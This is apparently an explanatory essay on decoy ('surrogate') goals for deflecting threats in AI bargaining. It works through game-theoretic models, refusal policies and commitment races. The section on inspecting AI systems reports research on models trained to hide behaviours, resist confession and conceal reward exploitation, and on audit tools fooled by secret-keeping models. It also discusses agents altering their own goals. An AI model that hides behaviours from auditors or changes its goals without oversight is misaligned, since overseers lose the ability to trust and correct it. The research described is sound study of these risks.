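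The merchant could still get his 5 by hiring someone who enjoys a fight. Oesterheld anticipated this but doubted that it would matter much. He suggested that clients often stick with their usual lawyer, and that it is hard to tell in advance how aggressive a lawyer will be. Kovarik suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. He added that the legal profession may already select for aggression, if lawyers have long served a purpose like this one. He thought Oesterheld's example was most likely to work for rare, one-off disputes, where there has been little chance for such selection.

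Neither of them had evidence about how well clients choose. The choice would probably be easier with AI agents, since an owner could put each candidate through thousands of practice negotiations before picking one. The other side might insist on testing the agent too.

In Oesterheld's second case, the agent has no client and changes its own goals, so the new goals govern everything it decides afterwards. If the caravan really came to dread water guns, it would expect resistance to bring something as bad as −2, not 9, and would be no keener to resist than before. The order of events is therefore very important, because an agent could commit itself to never giving in before it adopts the decoy. DiGiovanni explains that when an agent sets its demands, it has a stake in the threats it will face only if it already has the decoy goal. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, says only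 that the agent may need to adopt the decoy before making any other bargaining commitment.

### What the caravan would have to promise

Shah doubted that the two sides need an agreement. In his version, the caravan announces on its own that it will treat toy guns that fire foam darts like real ones. Anyone hit by a dart will fall over and play dead until the robbery ends, and the caravan will resist toy guns exactly as often as it would resist real ones. The caravan loses nothing if the bandits keep using real guns.

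Kovarik replied that the caravan would still benefit from making itself tougher before it issues the announcement. Bandits who realise this will commit to real guns first, so that toughness no longer helps the caravan. If each side believes it is moving first, the caravan commits to resisting, the bandits commit to real guns, and they end up at −2 each with people shot. In that case the decoy causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, because the caravan would have given in without it.

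Shah disagreed. He thought the point was to commit to not becoming tougher and then keep that commitment. He compared the caravan's position with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very accurate predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a smaller sum beside it. Once the box is full, you would gain by taking both sums, but people who would do that find the box empty. In Shah's view, an AI system that becomes tougher as soon as doing so benefits it is badly designed, and its designers should build a different one.

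Kovarik and Shah turned out to have different promises in mind. Kovarik's caravan promises to respond to toy guns in the same way as to real guns. It can keep this promise by resisting both, which is what the bandits fear. Shah's caravan promises to respond to toy guns as it would respond to real guns in a world where bandits had only real guns. In that world it would give in, so it has to give in to toy guns too. Shah concluded that bandits should switch to toy guns only if the caravan has made this second promise, and Kovarik agreed.

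But Kovarik did not see how anyone could make the promise. A world in which nobody had thought of decoys might have had a very different history, and it may not be clear who "you" would be in that world. He found the promise more realistic for an extremely powerful AI system, the case Shah had been thinking about. DiGiovanni has since tried to turn such promises into formal conditions.

They also disagreed about what the other side can observe. Shah argued that a merchant could build a reputation for using decoys honestly. Bandits would then bring toy guns to his caravans and real guns to everyone else's, so he would get 4 per ambush while his competitors got 3. Kovarik answered that bandits can see whether a caravan has accepted the toy-gun rule, but not whether it has become tougher than it would otherwise have been. If they can't tell the difference, a merchant who has become tougher gets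 9.

Kovarik still expects decoy goals to work in some settings, but he thinks they will fail more often than people might first suppose. He gave a 75% chance, which he called a wild guess, that the whole approach will turn out to restate methods people already use informally, with similar benefits and limits.

### Guarding the decoy, refusing it and helping bad actors

An agent that dreads water guns as much as real guns may start campaigning for a ban on water guns. The campaign would waste resources, and if it succeeded, bandits would have only real guns left to threaten with. Baumann's answer was to choose a decoy that hardly ever comes up. Kovarik suggests limiting the fear to people who have signed the contract, so that the agent doesn't mind children playing with water pistols. The principals could also leave their representatives' goals unchanged and agree among themselves to replace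 certain dangerous decisions with safer ones, so that the representatives have no new goal to protect.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this problem in language models. They wrote scenarios in which an AI agent could stop someone from burning money although nobody had made a threat, to see whether the agent would start pursuing the decoy goal for its own sake. The method with the fewest side effects first checks whether a message contains a decoy threat. If it doesn't, the model answers as it would have without the decoy. If it does, the method rewrites the message as an ordinary threat, and the model responds to that version, which doesn't mention decoys. They separated these steps partly because the model might be less inclined to give in if the prompt identified the threat as a decoy threat, since its user would come to no harm. This is a small-scale version of Kovarik's objection,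 in which the representative itself bargains harder.

A party may also refuse a decoy that would benefit it, to look tough. Bandits who eagerly accept water guns may reveal that they fear a real fight. Or a party may refuse this year's contract in the hope of a better one next year. Kovarik thinks such refusals are quite likely when the parties meet repeatedly and know little about each other, and he sees no simple way to prevent them. For a single encounter, he suggests that each side could tell a trusted third party in confidence what it wants, and the third party could then draw up a contract that suits both. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page examines when three obstacles to safe Pareto improvements can be overcome: signalling aggressiveness, higher demands, and the choice between rival improvements.

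Holding out for better terms makes sense because there is often more than one possible contract. Kovarik imagines two friends who each want to be the star of the evening, with the other in a supporting role. The star gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both insist on being the star, neither gets anything, and if both hold back, each gets 1. When both insist, a contract could assign the role by lottery, which would be better for both than nothing, but each friend wants the lottery weighted in his own favour. Oesterheld regards this as a limitation and not an objection, just as failing to cure cancer is not an objection to the smallpox vaccine.

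The last worry is that decoys will help people who should not be helped. Companies could use the same methods to avoid price wars, which cost them money but benefit their customers. Kovarik notes that any technique that makes cooperation easier carries this danger. Extortionists also keep whatever they extort, a problem that Baumann leaves to other measures. In the caravan game, a decoy that leaves the caravan's behaviour unchanged raises the bandits' income from 3 to 4, which makes banditry more attractive. If the caravan bargains harder instead, their income falls to −1. So the more correct Kovarik's main objection is, the less the decoy benefits bandits and the less reason they have to accept it.

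## The case for refusing threats or removing their target

The caravan game shows why a threatener might reject a decoy. Some people who worry about threats would rather remove what threateners target, or refuse to give in, than offer a decoy at all.

### Why an agent might get rid of its decoy

In Yudkowsky's example of the slip of paper, the AI system's goals are U = V + W, where V covers everything people really value and W is the added dread of the slip. Nobody would bother to produce such a slip if the AI didn't dread it. The AI would realise this and leave W out of its successor's goals. In Yudkowsky's terms, these goals are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would not choose to keep them.

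Baumann points out that the agent could also add decoys of its own, as its designers did. Alice now dreads the platinum sphere, so she has a reason to protect this first decoy with a second, and then the second with a third.

An agent has little reason to delete a decoy that is only slightly worse than the original threat, but it has as much reason to replace that decoy as it had to adopt one. Suppose that, by its present standards, the agent would lose 100 if a threat against its original goal were carried out and 101 if a threat against the decoy were, and that threateners follow through with probability 0.08. If it keeps the decoy, its expected loss is 8.08. If it deletes the decoy, threateners return to the original goal and its expected loss is 8, a reduction of only 0.08. If it instead switches to a new decoy that it doesn't yet care about, it expects to lose nothing.

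A series of harmless decoys would not directly harm the principal, but threateners have to know which one is current for it to absorb their threats. Baumann notes that Alice has a strong incentive to keep her decoy, the sphere, secret, because people who learn about it may threaten to make one. But a threatener who doesn't know about it will threaten her life instead.

As a fix, Yudkowsky suggested that W could describe something that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would then be bad by the AI's own standards, because its successor would no longer try to prevent these events. He added that the AI should care about W only enough to make a small effort to prevent it. But a decoy deflects extortion only if the AI considers it about as bad as the threat it replaces, and an AI would go to great lengths to prevent a natural event that bad. Baumann's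 scalable decoy might help, since the AI could treat one natural instance as a minor nuisance and a million deliberate ones as a catastrophe. The AI would still gain, though, by switching to a new decoy for the deliberate ones.

Baumann proposes that the agent commit to leaving its goals alone, for instance by caring about keeping them for their own sake, but he admits that it isn't clear how to implement this. A system that cannot change its goals at all might later discover a good reason to change them. DiGiovanni warns that if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, they might prevent it from adopting a decoy after a war that left no humans to ask. He suggests an exception for that case. If the developers built the decoy in from the start, the ban would cause less trouble because it would protect the decoy from deletion.

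Baumann also replies that some agents would not need to change their goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the best overall policy for responding to whatever might happen and sticks to it. If the best policy is to treat a threat to make a sphere like a death threat, the agent does so without disliking spheres. It has no extra goal to delete, which answers Yudkowsky's objection for agents of that kind. However, such an agent must be able to pay 10 to prevent something it doesn't mind, simply because its policy requires it. An agent that can do that might also be able to follow a policy of never paying.

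### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to reduce what threateners can target. If an AI system contains a complete description of human values, it also contains a description of the worst possible outcome by those values, which is the most effective thing to threaten it with. A simple error that reversed its goals would make it pursue that outcome. Yudkowsky calls the danger of such fates worse than death "hyperexistential risk".

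Yudkowsky therefore proposes that an early AI system, built to carry out limited tasks, should never represent human values in full, and especially should have no description of what people would consider worse than death. It would avoid affecting the world in ways its operators had not approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing to identify them. Yudkowsky accepts that any AI powerful enough to be very useful is close to one that could kill everyone, and that designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead there. But he thinks they can stay well away from fates worse than death, because far fewer errors would lead to those than would only kill people.

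This would rule out an early system whose aim is to learn everything people value. Yudkowsky thinks it might still learn from examples labelled by humans, if the labellers gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

Two readers of Yudkowsky's article objected. One pointed out that such a system would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and that it would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with being in pain. The second objection has more force for today's large language models, which learn from human writing that includes a great deal about what people fear most. Developers could try to keep this information out of a system's goals, but Yudkowsky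 wanted a system that didn't have it at all.

The proposal would have a limited effect against threats. A threatener would gain no extra leverage over the AI by threatening torture instead of death, but it could still threaten death. It could also threaten the AI's owners directly, since they know which outcomes they dread.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, proposed a similar idea that doesn't change what the system knows. Baumann describes it as putting a floor under the utility function, the scale on which an agent ranks outcomes. Armstrong would set the floor so low that the world could fall below it only if some AI deliberately caused this. The agent would treat all outcomes below the floor as equally bad, so a threatener would have no reason to threaten anything worse than the floor.

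A scaled-down version of the floor in the basic threat game shows that its effect depends on how the threatener responds. Suppose the representative counts any harm above 50 as 50, so it gives in only when the chance of execution is above 10/50, or 0.20. If a threatener ignores the floor and threatens a harm of 100 that it would carry out with probability 0.12, the representative refuses and the principal loses 12 on average, 2 more than it would have lost by giving in. If the threatener instead reduces its threat to 50, because a larger one gives it no extra leverage, the average loss is 6. The real floor would do nothing about ordinary extortion, because it would be set at an outcome worse than anything likely to happen by accident.

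Armstrong also proposed a goal meant to give good results when an AI pursues it and no bad results when an AI pursues its opposite. He picks two excellent outcomes, scores one 1 and the other −1, and scores everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, the AI does something excellent whether it maximises or minimises its score. The worst outcome anyone could threaten it with would also be excellent. But the AI would be indifferent among all other outcomes, including most of the ones people care about.

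### Refusing to pay

Under all these proposals, the target still loses something to some threats. A target that everyone knows will never give in might receive no threats, and so lose neither the 10 nor the 100. People often feel strongly that one should not give in to extortion, and *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, suggests that this may be because giving in encourages others to try it. Some governments have a policy of not giving in to hostage takers.

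*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the most detailed theoretical defence of refusing threats. An agent following the older causal decision theory chooses the act that will cause the best results from now on. Under functional decision theory, the agent instead considers which decision its way of reasoning should produce, given that other people may have predicted that decision and acted on the prediction.

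"Functional Decision Theory" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory reasons that if she were someone who refused, the blackmailer would have predicted this and never started the program. The victim would therefore refuse, so the blackmailer never threatens her.

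If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a victim who refuses will occasionally suffer the full loss. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that with an error rate of 0.09%, refusing loses her $900 on average and paying loses her $1,000, so she should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter. At 0.11%, refusing would lose her $1,100, so she should pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would lose her only $110.) So even under this defence, she should refuse only if the error rate is low enough.

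In the basic threat game, with R = 10 and T = 100, suppose a target known to pay receives a threat in every encounter and loses 10 each time. A target known to refuse does better only if threateners carry out a threat against it in fewer than 10% of encounters. This break-even rate is R/T, as before, but it is now a share of all encounters, including those without a threat.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that anyone building an agent that might face this kind of blackmail should build one that refuses. An agent that follows causal decision theory would also choose to refuse if it could decide early enough, and would give something up to be able to bind itself to that choice. The case for refusal therefore depends on whether threateners know what the target will do and respond to it, rather than on which decision theory is right.

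### How sure the threatener has to be

Suppose a threatener gains R if the target gives in, but must carry out the threat and lose C if the target refuses. If it thinks the target will refuse with probability b, it expects to gain (1 − b) × R and lose b × C, so the threat is worth making unless b is at least R/(R + C). With R = 10 and C = 10, the threatener won't make the threat if it thinks refusal is at least 50% likely. If C is only 1, it will make the threat unless it thinks refusal is at least 91% likely. A policy of refusal therefore works worst against threats that would do the threatener little harm to carry out, and the target still loses 100 each time a threatener misjudges it and carries out the threat.

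The target can also give in to threats just rarely enough that the threatener doesn't gain by making them, as Mikhail Samin recommends in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A fair agreement gives each player 2, a player who drives on while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash gives each player −100. If the other player has vowed to drive on, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The other player then averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 they would get from the fair agreement.

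In the basic threat game, the target would have to give in with a probability slightly below C/(R + C). If C is 10, the target gives in just under half the time, and if it receives a threat anyway, it loses about 55 on average instead of 100. If C is 1, the target can give in only about 9% of the time and loses about 92. So the softer policy helps least when C is small, which is also when outright refusal is weakest. The target also has to know C, which in Baumann's version of the game only the threatener knows. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in.

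Readers of Samin's post pointed out that threats can be hard to tell from warnings. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is giving a warning, in Schelling's sense, because it would want to do so anyway. An owner who refused to pay on principle would lose the house. But a threatener can also try to appear to have no choice. One reader compared this to a company that sends its customers to staff who have no authority to offer them anything. Samin replied that an agent should not give in to an obstacle that someone put there to influence it, but the agent first has to find out whether someone did.

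### Threateners can commit too

In the blackmail example, the victim settles on a policy and the blackmailer adapts to it. DiGiovanni's essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* questions why the victim's policy should come first. The victim refuses to let her policy depend on the blackmailer's because that would make her easy to exploit. But the blackmailer can reason the same way and commit to carrying out the threat whatever her policy is. DiGiovanni adds that this commitment may look foolish afterwards and still have been a reasonable gamble, if the blackmailer expected most victims to pay.

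Updateless decision theory also does not settle who adapts to whom. If both sides ignore what they learn about each other's commitments, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each does well to drive on if it expects the other to swerve, but their expectations may not match. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out how other people's choices depend on an agent's way of deciding, which an agent would need to know here. One commenter on Samin's post thought that some differences between the two sides might favour targets, who could cooperate with each other, but that other differences might favour threateners.

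Daniel Kokotajlo's central argument in *The Commitment Races problem* is that if whoever commits first has the advantage, both sides will want to hurry. He argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and give in to believable threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once they crash. Committing "first" depends less on timing than on how much each side has learned about the other when it commits. An agent gains by committing before it knows much about its opponent, so it may commit before it has thought things through.

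One objection is that an AI system would surely be too intelligent to make such a mistake. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make it decide while it is less wise than it will later become. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people and may care less about their reputations. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been physically able to commit to it.

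Attempts to solve the problem of commitment races have had mixed results. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the method could stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

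Better ways to commit would help both those who make threats and those who refuse them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. It also notes that a commitment may be believable only if no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents. A policy of refusal has the same drawback, since a government or company that can reverse the policy under pressure will find it harder to convince threateners that it will refuse.

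None of this shows that catastrophic conflict is likely, and DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents mostly to avoid it. But a target can't rely on a policy of refusing threats to prevent every threat, and it bears the full harm of those that remain.

### A decoy first and refusal afterwards

Refusal may also provoke the punishment that Baumann warned of when discussing threatener-neutrality. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can earn the threatener respect in groups such as the mafia, but says that doing so probably harms the threatener more often than it helps.

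Baumann's remedy was to have a neutral decoy in place before adopting a policy such as refusal. The next table gives the target's average loss per encounter, again with R = 10 and T = 100 and assuming that a target known to pay always receives a threat:

| How often threateners carry out a threat against a known refuser | Target always pays | Target refuses, no decoy | Target refuses, threats hit the decoy |
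|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In 5% of encounters | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| In 15% of encounters | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If the decoy works, refusing is best in every row, even when threateners carry out threats so often that refusing without a decoy would be worse than paying. But threateners may stop using the decoy once the target refuses to pay. A threatener who wants to frighten other potential refusers has to harm something they care about. If they have no decoys of their own, harming Alice through her platinum sphere will not frighten them, so her life is the more useful target.

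Threateners may also anticipate the refusal. If Kovarik's bandits expect a merchant to introduce the water-gun rule this year and begin resisting next year, they have good reason to keep their real guns from the start.

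## Whether a threatener would choose the decoy

A decoy absorbs a threat only if the threatener picks it. Bob will threaten to make the platinum sphere, instead of threatening Alice's life, if he believes she dreads the sphere and if that threat suits him at least as well. Baumann considers these two conditions the key obstacles to using decoys in practice.

### A goal that leaves no traces

Alice sees doctors and looks both ways before she crosses the road, so Bob can be confident that she wants to live. A good decoy gives him no such evidence, because it hardly ever affects what she does. Baumann concludes that if behaviour is the main evidence about goals, a decoy cannot be both convincing and free of side effects. Bob will believe that Alice still has her original goal and go on threatening it.

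Alice could spend money on preventing spheres to show that she dreads them, but in the basic threat game this would not leave her better off. With R = 10, T = 100 and P = 0.08, a decoy that Bob believes in saves her 8 per threat on average. Someone who only pretended to dread spheres would also save 8 if Bob believed her, so she would match any spending below that amount. Alice would therefore have to spend everything the decoy saves her to distinguish herself from a pretender. At P = 0.12, a pretender would save 10 by refusing to pay, while Alice would pay and save nothing. Repeated encounters make it easier for Alice to distinguish herself, since a pretender who refuses may give herself away, but somebody still has to make the first sphere threat.

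Once Alice dreads the sphere, she would rather nobody knew that she does, so Baumann thinks she would find it easier to announce the change before she makes it. But Bob would then have only her word that she went through with it.

### Inspecting an AI system

Baumann's proposed solution is to build AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. DiGiovanni lists a related possibility as an open question. If an owner gives an AI system a decoy goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side might only have to verify the change of goal, without working out how the owner would have bargained without a decoy.

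The owner announces the decoy, so the threatener knows what to look for. But the threatener must also rule out a hidden exception, such as a disposition to dread spheres during tests and ignore them when real money is at stake. The owner has a strong incentive to conceal such an exception.

Researchers have had some success locating a known objective inside a model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), they planted three odd objectives in each of two language models, including promoting an invented dessert and defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and then isolated internal activity linked to each objective. Suppressing that activity eliminated the behaviour on the test questions, though it could make the answers generic. An owner might use the same technique to switch off a decoy after the threatener has inspected it.

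Finding a hidden behaviour is harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 concealed behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools.

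The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared when the models had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession, and an owner with something to hide could choose that method. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards. A stronger investigator would probably find more, but stronger models might also hide things better.

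A threatener cannot rely on asking the AI system directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this. When asked to review its own answers, the model never reported the problem. The researchers then trained a second, "honest" persona with access to the same internal states. This persona identified the flaw the model was exploiting. To use this method, a threatener would have to train such a persona on the target's system or trust one that the owner had trained.

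Other tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that one such method produces verifiably false statements, and that more training does not make them less frequent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training such a tool on a model that keeps a secret can leave the tool unable to detect particular concepts. A threatener would therefore be unwise to rely on a tool that the target supplied.

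Better tools will not remove every limit on what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans, and that watching it perform many tasks need not help. An AI system that lets somebody make a sphere may not mind spheres, or it may mind them and plan badly. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) accept that many goals can explain the same behaviour and estimate how likely each one is. Their estimates narrowed as they added examples, mainly in tests on a model trained to avoid toxic language. Decoys are hard to audit this way because the situations that would reveal them rarely arise, so an auditor would have to stage them.

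A threatener only needs to know how the target will respond, not what it wants. It could present a copy of the target's AI system with thousands of simulated threats and count how often it gives in. But the results can depend heavily on how the auditor sets up the tests. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. In Petri, one AI system stages situations for another, and further AI systems score the result from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing AI a real codebase for inspiration, the average score for cheating on impossible programming tasks fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of models. Records of the tested model's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case, and most of that effect came from a short summary that accompanied the records. They found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. A threatener and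 a target who audited the same AI system might therefore disagree about how seriously it takes the decoy.

The threatener must also know that it is dealing with the system it tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "attestation", a verifiable claim that the other side can use without trusting whoever issued it. Its examples include an agent's model version, permissions and guardrails, but not the agent's goals. A certified model version would at least stop the owner from swapping systems after the test. The three-step method of Oesterheld and colleagues rewrites a decoy threat as an ordinary one before the model responds. This method might be easier to certify than a goal, because ordinary program code runs the steps in a fixed order. But the language model carries out each step, so the threatener would still have to test how reliably it does so.

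In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä points out that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it. For example, an owner might arrange for a second system to block payments over spheres. Leskelä suggests that rival AI systems might jointly build an arbitrator, with far more computing power than any of them, solely to verify commitments, though running it might cost more than the resulting agreements were worth.

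An arbitrator would also protect the target's bargaining position. If Bob could read everything in the mind of Alice's representative, he would learn the largest demand it would accept. With P = 0.12 and T = 100, that is 12, so he would demand almost 12 instead of 10. An arbitrator could tell him only that the representative takes sphere threats seriously.

An owner using the methods of late 2026 could give a threatener useful evidence of how an AI system usually responds to decoy threats, but could not prove that the system has no hidden exceptions.

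### What it costs to make the decoy attractive

Even if Bob has no doubts about the sphere, he may have private reasons to prefer the original threat. For example, he may own a gun but not know anyone who sells platinum. Alice can make the decoy more attractive to allow for reasons she doesn't know about, but then she will have to concede more.

Baumann measured this trade-off in a 2019 model. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from executing the original threat and θ_S its payoff from executing the decoy threat. Only the threatener knows these numbers, and it chooses the decoy when θ_S is larger. If p is the chance that a threat ends in execution, the decoy saves the target, on average,

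p × T × Pr(θ_S > θ_O).

To find the cost, Baumann used the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two parties split the gains from a deal. It maximises the product of what each gains compared with having no deal. Without a deal, the target expects to lose αT and the threatener αC, where α is the credibility of the threat, between 0 and 1. If the target concedes R, it is better off by αT − R and the threatener by αC + R. The product is largest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

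R = α(T − C) / 2.

Making execution one unit less bad for the threatener therefore raises the concession by α/2. The expected bargaining loss is α/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, with that difference counted as zero whenever the threatener keeps the original threat.

In Baumann's example, the two payoffs are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, and m is how much higher the threatener's payoff from the decoy threat is on average. The difference between the payoffs then has mean m and variance 2. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, the threatener chooses the decoy with probability Φ(m/√2), and having that option raises its average payoff by mΦ(m/√2) + e^(−m²/4)/√π. The table's last column assumes T = 100, p = 0.05 and α = 0.5, so the net gain is 5 times the second column minus a quarter of the third.

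| m | Chance of deflection | Threatener's average saving | Target's net gain per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.01 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

A decoy threat that is no less costly on average still has a drawback for the target, because the threatener can now choose whichever threat has the lower cost. The net gain peaks at about 4.18, near m = 2.65. If Alice knew Bob's costs, a very slight advantage would deflect every threat and the gain would be almost 5, so not knowing them reduces the gain by about a sixth.

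A decoy would work better if the threatener's payoff from it rose and fell with the payoff from the original threat. If the two payoffs had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0, a decoy with m = 1 would deflect 99% of threats, for a net gain of about 4.7. This supports Baumann's advice to choose such a decoy.

In the normal example, a decoy that is unattractive enough to threateners always leaves the target a tiny gain, so Baumann is not quite right that for some values of T, p and α, no decoy may be worth adopting, however attractive it is to threateners. Suppose the harm is only four times the spread in the threatener's costs, so T = 4. A decoy with m = 0 now loses the target 0.04 per threat, but one with m = −2, which threateners usually find more costly than the original threat, gains it 0.003. The second decoy deflects only 8% of threats, but the threateners who choose it usually prefer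 it only slightly, so it hardly weakens the target's bargaining position.

The remark can be correct when extreme differences between the payoffs are more common. If these differences followed a Laplace distribution with the same variance but fatter tails, threateners who chose an unattractive decoy would prefer it by 1 on average. The target would gain 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 from each deflection but lose 0.25 in bargaining, so no decoy would be worthwhile. But this matters only when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty, and people who propose decoys worry about very large harms.

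A more serious limitation is that the model fixes both the number of threats and the chance that each is carried out. In Baumann's basic game, the threatener carries out a threat whenever it benefits from doing so, so it would more often carry out a threat that is easier to execute. These executions would do no harm, but the target would have to take such threats more seriously. Threats that are easier to carry out should also be more numerous. With T = 100 and α = 0.5, the bargaining formula gives a concession of about 25 if C is small. Executed threats add 5, so the target loses about 30 per threat without a decoy, compared with about 26 with the best one. If the decoy attracted a sixth more threats, it would no longer reduce the target's total loss.

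### Overcoming the threatener's doubts

That model assumes the threatener knows exactly how well each threat would work. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) instead has the threatener estimate how vulnerable the target is through each goal. Whether the threatener chooses the decoy then depends on its attitude to risk. A threatener that likes gambles may accept a decoy that looks slightly less promising on average, but one that would suffer badly if the target turned out not to care is much harder to persuade.

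Suppose Bob knows how much Alice values her life but can only estimate how much she dreads the sphere. In Baumann's example of a cautious threatener, if Bob's estimate is likely to be right within a factor of 2.7, it must be about 1.6 times the value she puts on her life before he would threaten her with the sphere instead. If it is likely to be right only within a factor of 7.4, it must be 7.4 times that value. Baumann thinks Alice can mostly influence the estimate and not the uncertainty, so she might have to convince Bob that she dreads the sphere much more than she values her life.

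One remedy is to give the threatener a discount, as DiGiovanni's "concession equivalence" rule does. Under this rule, the AI agent in the advertising example would treat burning $99 as seriously as spending $100 on hostile advertisements. A one-dollar discount is enough if the rival fully believes the agent will do this, but the agent can offer a larger one if she has doubts.

The less a threatener trusts that a decoy goal is genuine, the less a decoy threat must cost to carry out for the threatener to choose it. Suppose a threatener is committed to carrying out its threat if refused, doing so would cost it 10, and the target gives in to 60% of demands for 10. The original threat is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to the threatener. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the decoy is genuine, and that the target will refuse if it is not, it expects a decoy threat to succeed 0.9 × 60%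 = 54% of the time. The decoy threat is then worth at least as much as the original only if carrying it out costs no more than about 7.4. At 50% trust, that limit falls to about 1.4. Below one-third trust, the threatener prefers the original threat even if carrying out the decoy threat costs nothing.

By Baumann's bargaining formula, again with a credibility of 0.5, those two discounts would raise the concession by about 0.7 and 2.1. They would also attract new threats. A threatener who trusts the target and would lose 10 by carrying out the threat won't make it if refusal is at least 50% likely. If the loss falls to 7.4, that limit rises to about 57%, and if it falls to 1.4, to about 88%. A target that refuses 55% of the time may receive no threats now, but it would start to receive them if it offered either discount.

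The other remedy is to give in less often to original threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest it because their agent responds equally to both kinds of threat, which leaves the threatener indifferent, so it may choose the harmful one. Giving in less often can also deflect threateners who would lose more by carrying out the decoy threat. If they would lose 12 instead of 10, a threatener who trusts the target expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 from the decoy threat, compared with 2 from the original. If the target gives in to slightly less than 56% of original threats, the decoy becomes the better choice, and threats are no more profitable than before.

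Refusing original threats more often harms the target when a threatener ignores the decoy, perhaps because the threatener has never heard of it or doesn't understand it. If the target refuses four percentage points more often, it loses another 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 on average per original threat, since a refusal loses it 100 instead of 10. A deflected threat saves it 40, so the change benefits the target if it causes more than about one threatener in twelve to switch to the decoy. But refusing more often can't make up for a lack of trust. If the threatener thinks there is less than a five in six chance that the decoy is genuine, and executing a decoy threat would lose it 10, then making that threat is worth less to it than making none. The policy also makes threateners worse off, so it may provoke the punishment that Baumann warns about.

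### Threateners whom the decoy would miss

Some threateners want to do the harm anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues define a threat as an act that the threatener would not otherwise be interested in, but their example shows how hard that is to guarantee. A threatener who runs advertisements attacking a competitor may win some of his customers. If she expects $40 of extra business from $100 of advertising, the advertisements have a net cost of $60, so she will not burn $100 instead. For the decoy to work, the agent would have to respond just as strongly when she burned slightly less than $60. If the advertisements would bring in more than they cost, no decoy could stop her, because she would run them whatever the agent did.

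Other threateners carry out threats to influence an audience. A gangster who burns down a shop also frightens other shopkeepers. Whether a decoy would work equally well for him depends on what he wants them to learn. If they doubt that he will carry out a threat even when it hurts him, burning his own money could convince them. If they need to see what will happen to their own shops, burning money won't convince them unless they have decoys too.

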